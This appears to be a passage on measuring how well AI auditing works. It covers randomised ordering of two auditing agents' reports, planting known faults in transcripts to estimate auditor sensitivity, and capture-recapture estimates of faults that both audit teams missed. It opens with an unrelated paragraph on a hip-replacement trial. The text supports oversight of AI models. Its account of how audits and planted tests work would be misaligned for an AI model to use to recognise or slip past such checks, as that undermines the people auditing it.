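Patients are often willing to take part in randomised trials. In a small British study, *Hybrid versus cemented implants for total hip replacement*, researchers screened 63 patients over about six months and randomised 40 of them to one of two kinds of hip replacement. Of the 36 who remained in the study, five didn't receive the treatment they were assigned. The same problem would make the results of a larger trial less clear, but the study suggests that such a trial is feasible.

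AI evaluators seldom need to randomise, because they can run both tests on the same model. If three experts each spent five minutes on each of the 1,170 answers in the earlier comparison of two model judges, the labelling would take about 290 hours. That is roughly seven weeks of work for one person, which a large AI company could easily pay for.

Random choice helps when evaluators want to know how a test affects people's decisions. A developer could run two auditing agents on every internal version of a model, then choose at random which report to show the engineers first. The engineers would record what they planned to do, then see the other report. The developer could then count how often each agent's report led to a useful fix, without hiding a serious warning from anyone before release. This would roughly double the computation needed for the audits and delay each decision slightly.

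### Planted faults and second audits

Developers can also check auditors during ordinary audits. Someone outside the audit team would slip models or transcripts with known faults into the queue, along with some clean ones, without telling the auditors which they were. This would be more realistic than a special test, in which auditors may try harder than usual.

If one in 20 transcripts contained a planted fault, an auditor who read 400 transcripts would see 20 planted faults. Finding 16 of them would suggest a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to identify an auditor who misses most faults, and it would become more precise as results accumulated. The transcripts with planted faults would add about 5% to the auditor's reading, and the clean transcripts would add a little more. Whole models with planted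 faults would cost much more to prepare, and developers would have to replace them regularly because auditors would learn to recognise them.

Planted faults show whether auditors find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. A second audit by a separate team can give some idea of the faults that nobody expected. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If the teams' chances of finding each fault are independent, it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at:

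12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different faults, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method underestimates the total if some faults are easy for everyone to find. This is likely when both teams use the same tools, so an evaluator should treat four as a minimum.

Repeating a whole audit costs almost as much as doing it the first time, and the company has to give a second team access to its secrets. Repeating a random fifth of the work would add about 20% to the cost. A regulator could choose that fifth after the first team had finished, so the auditors couldn't know in advance which findings someone else would check.
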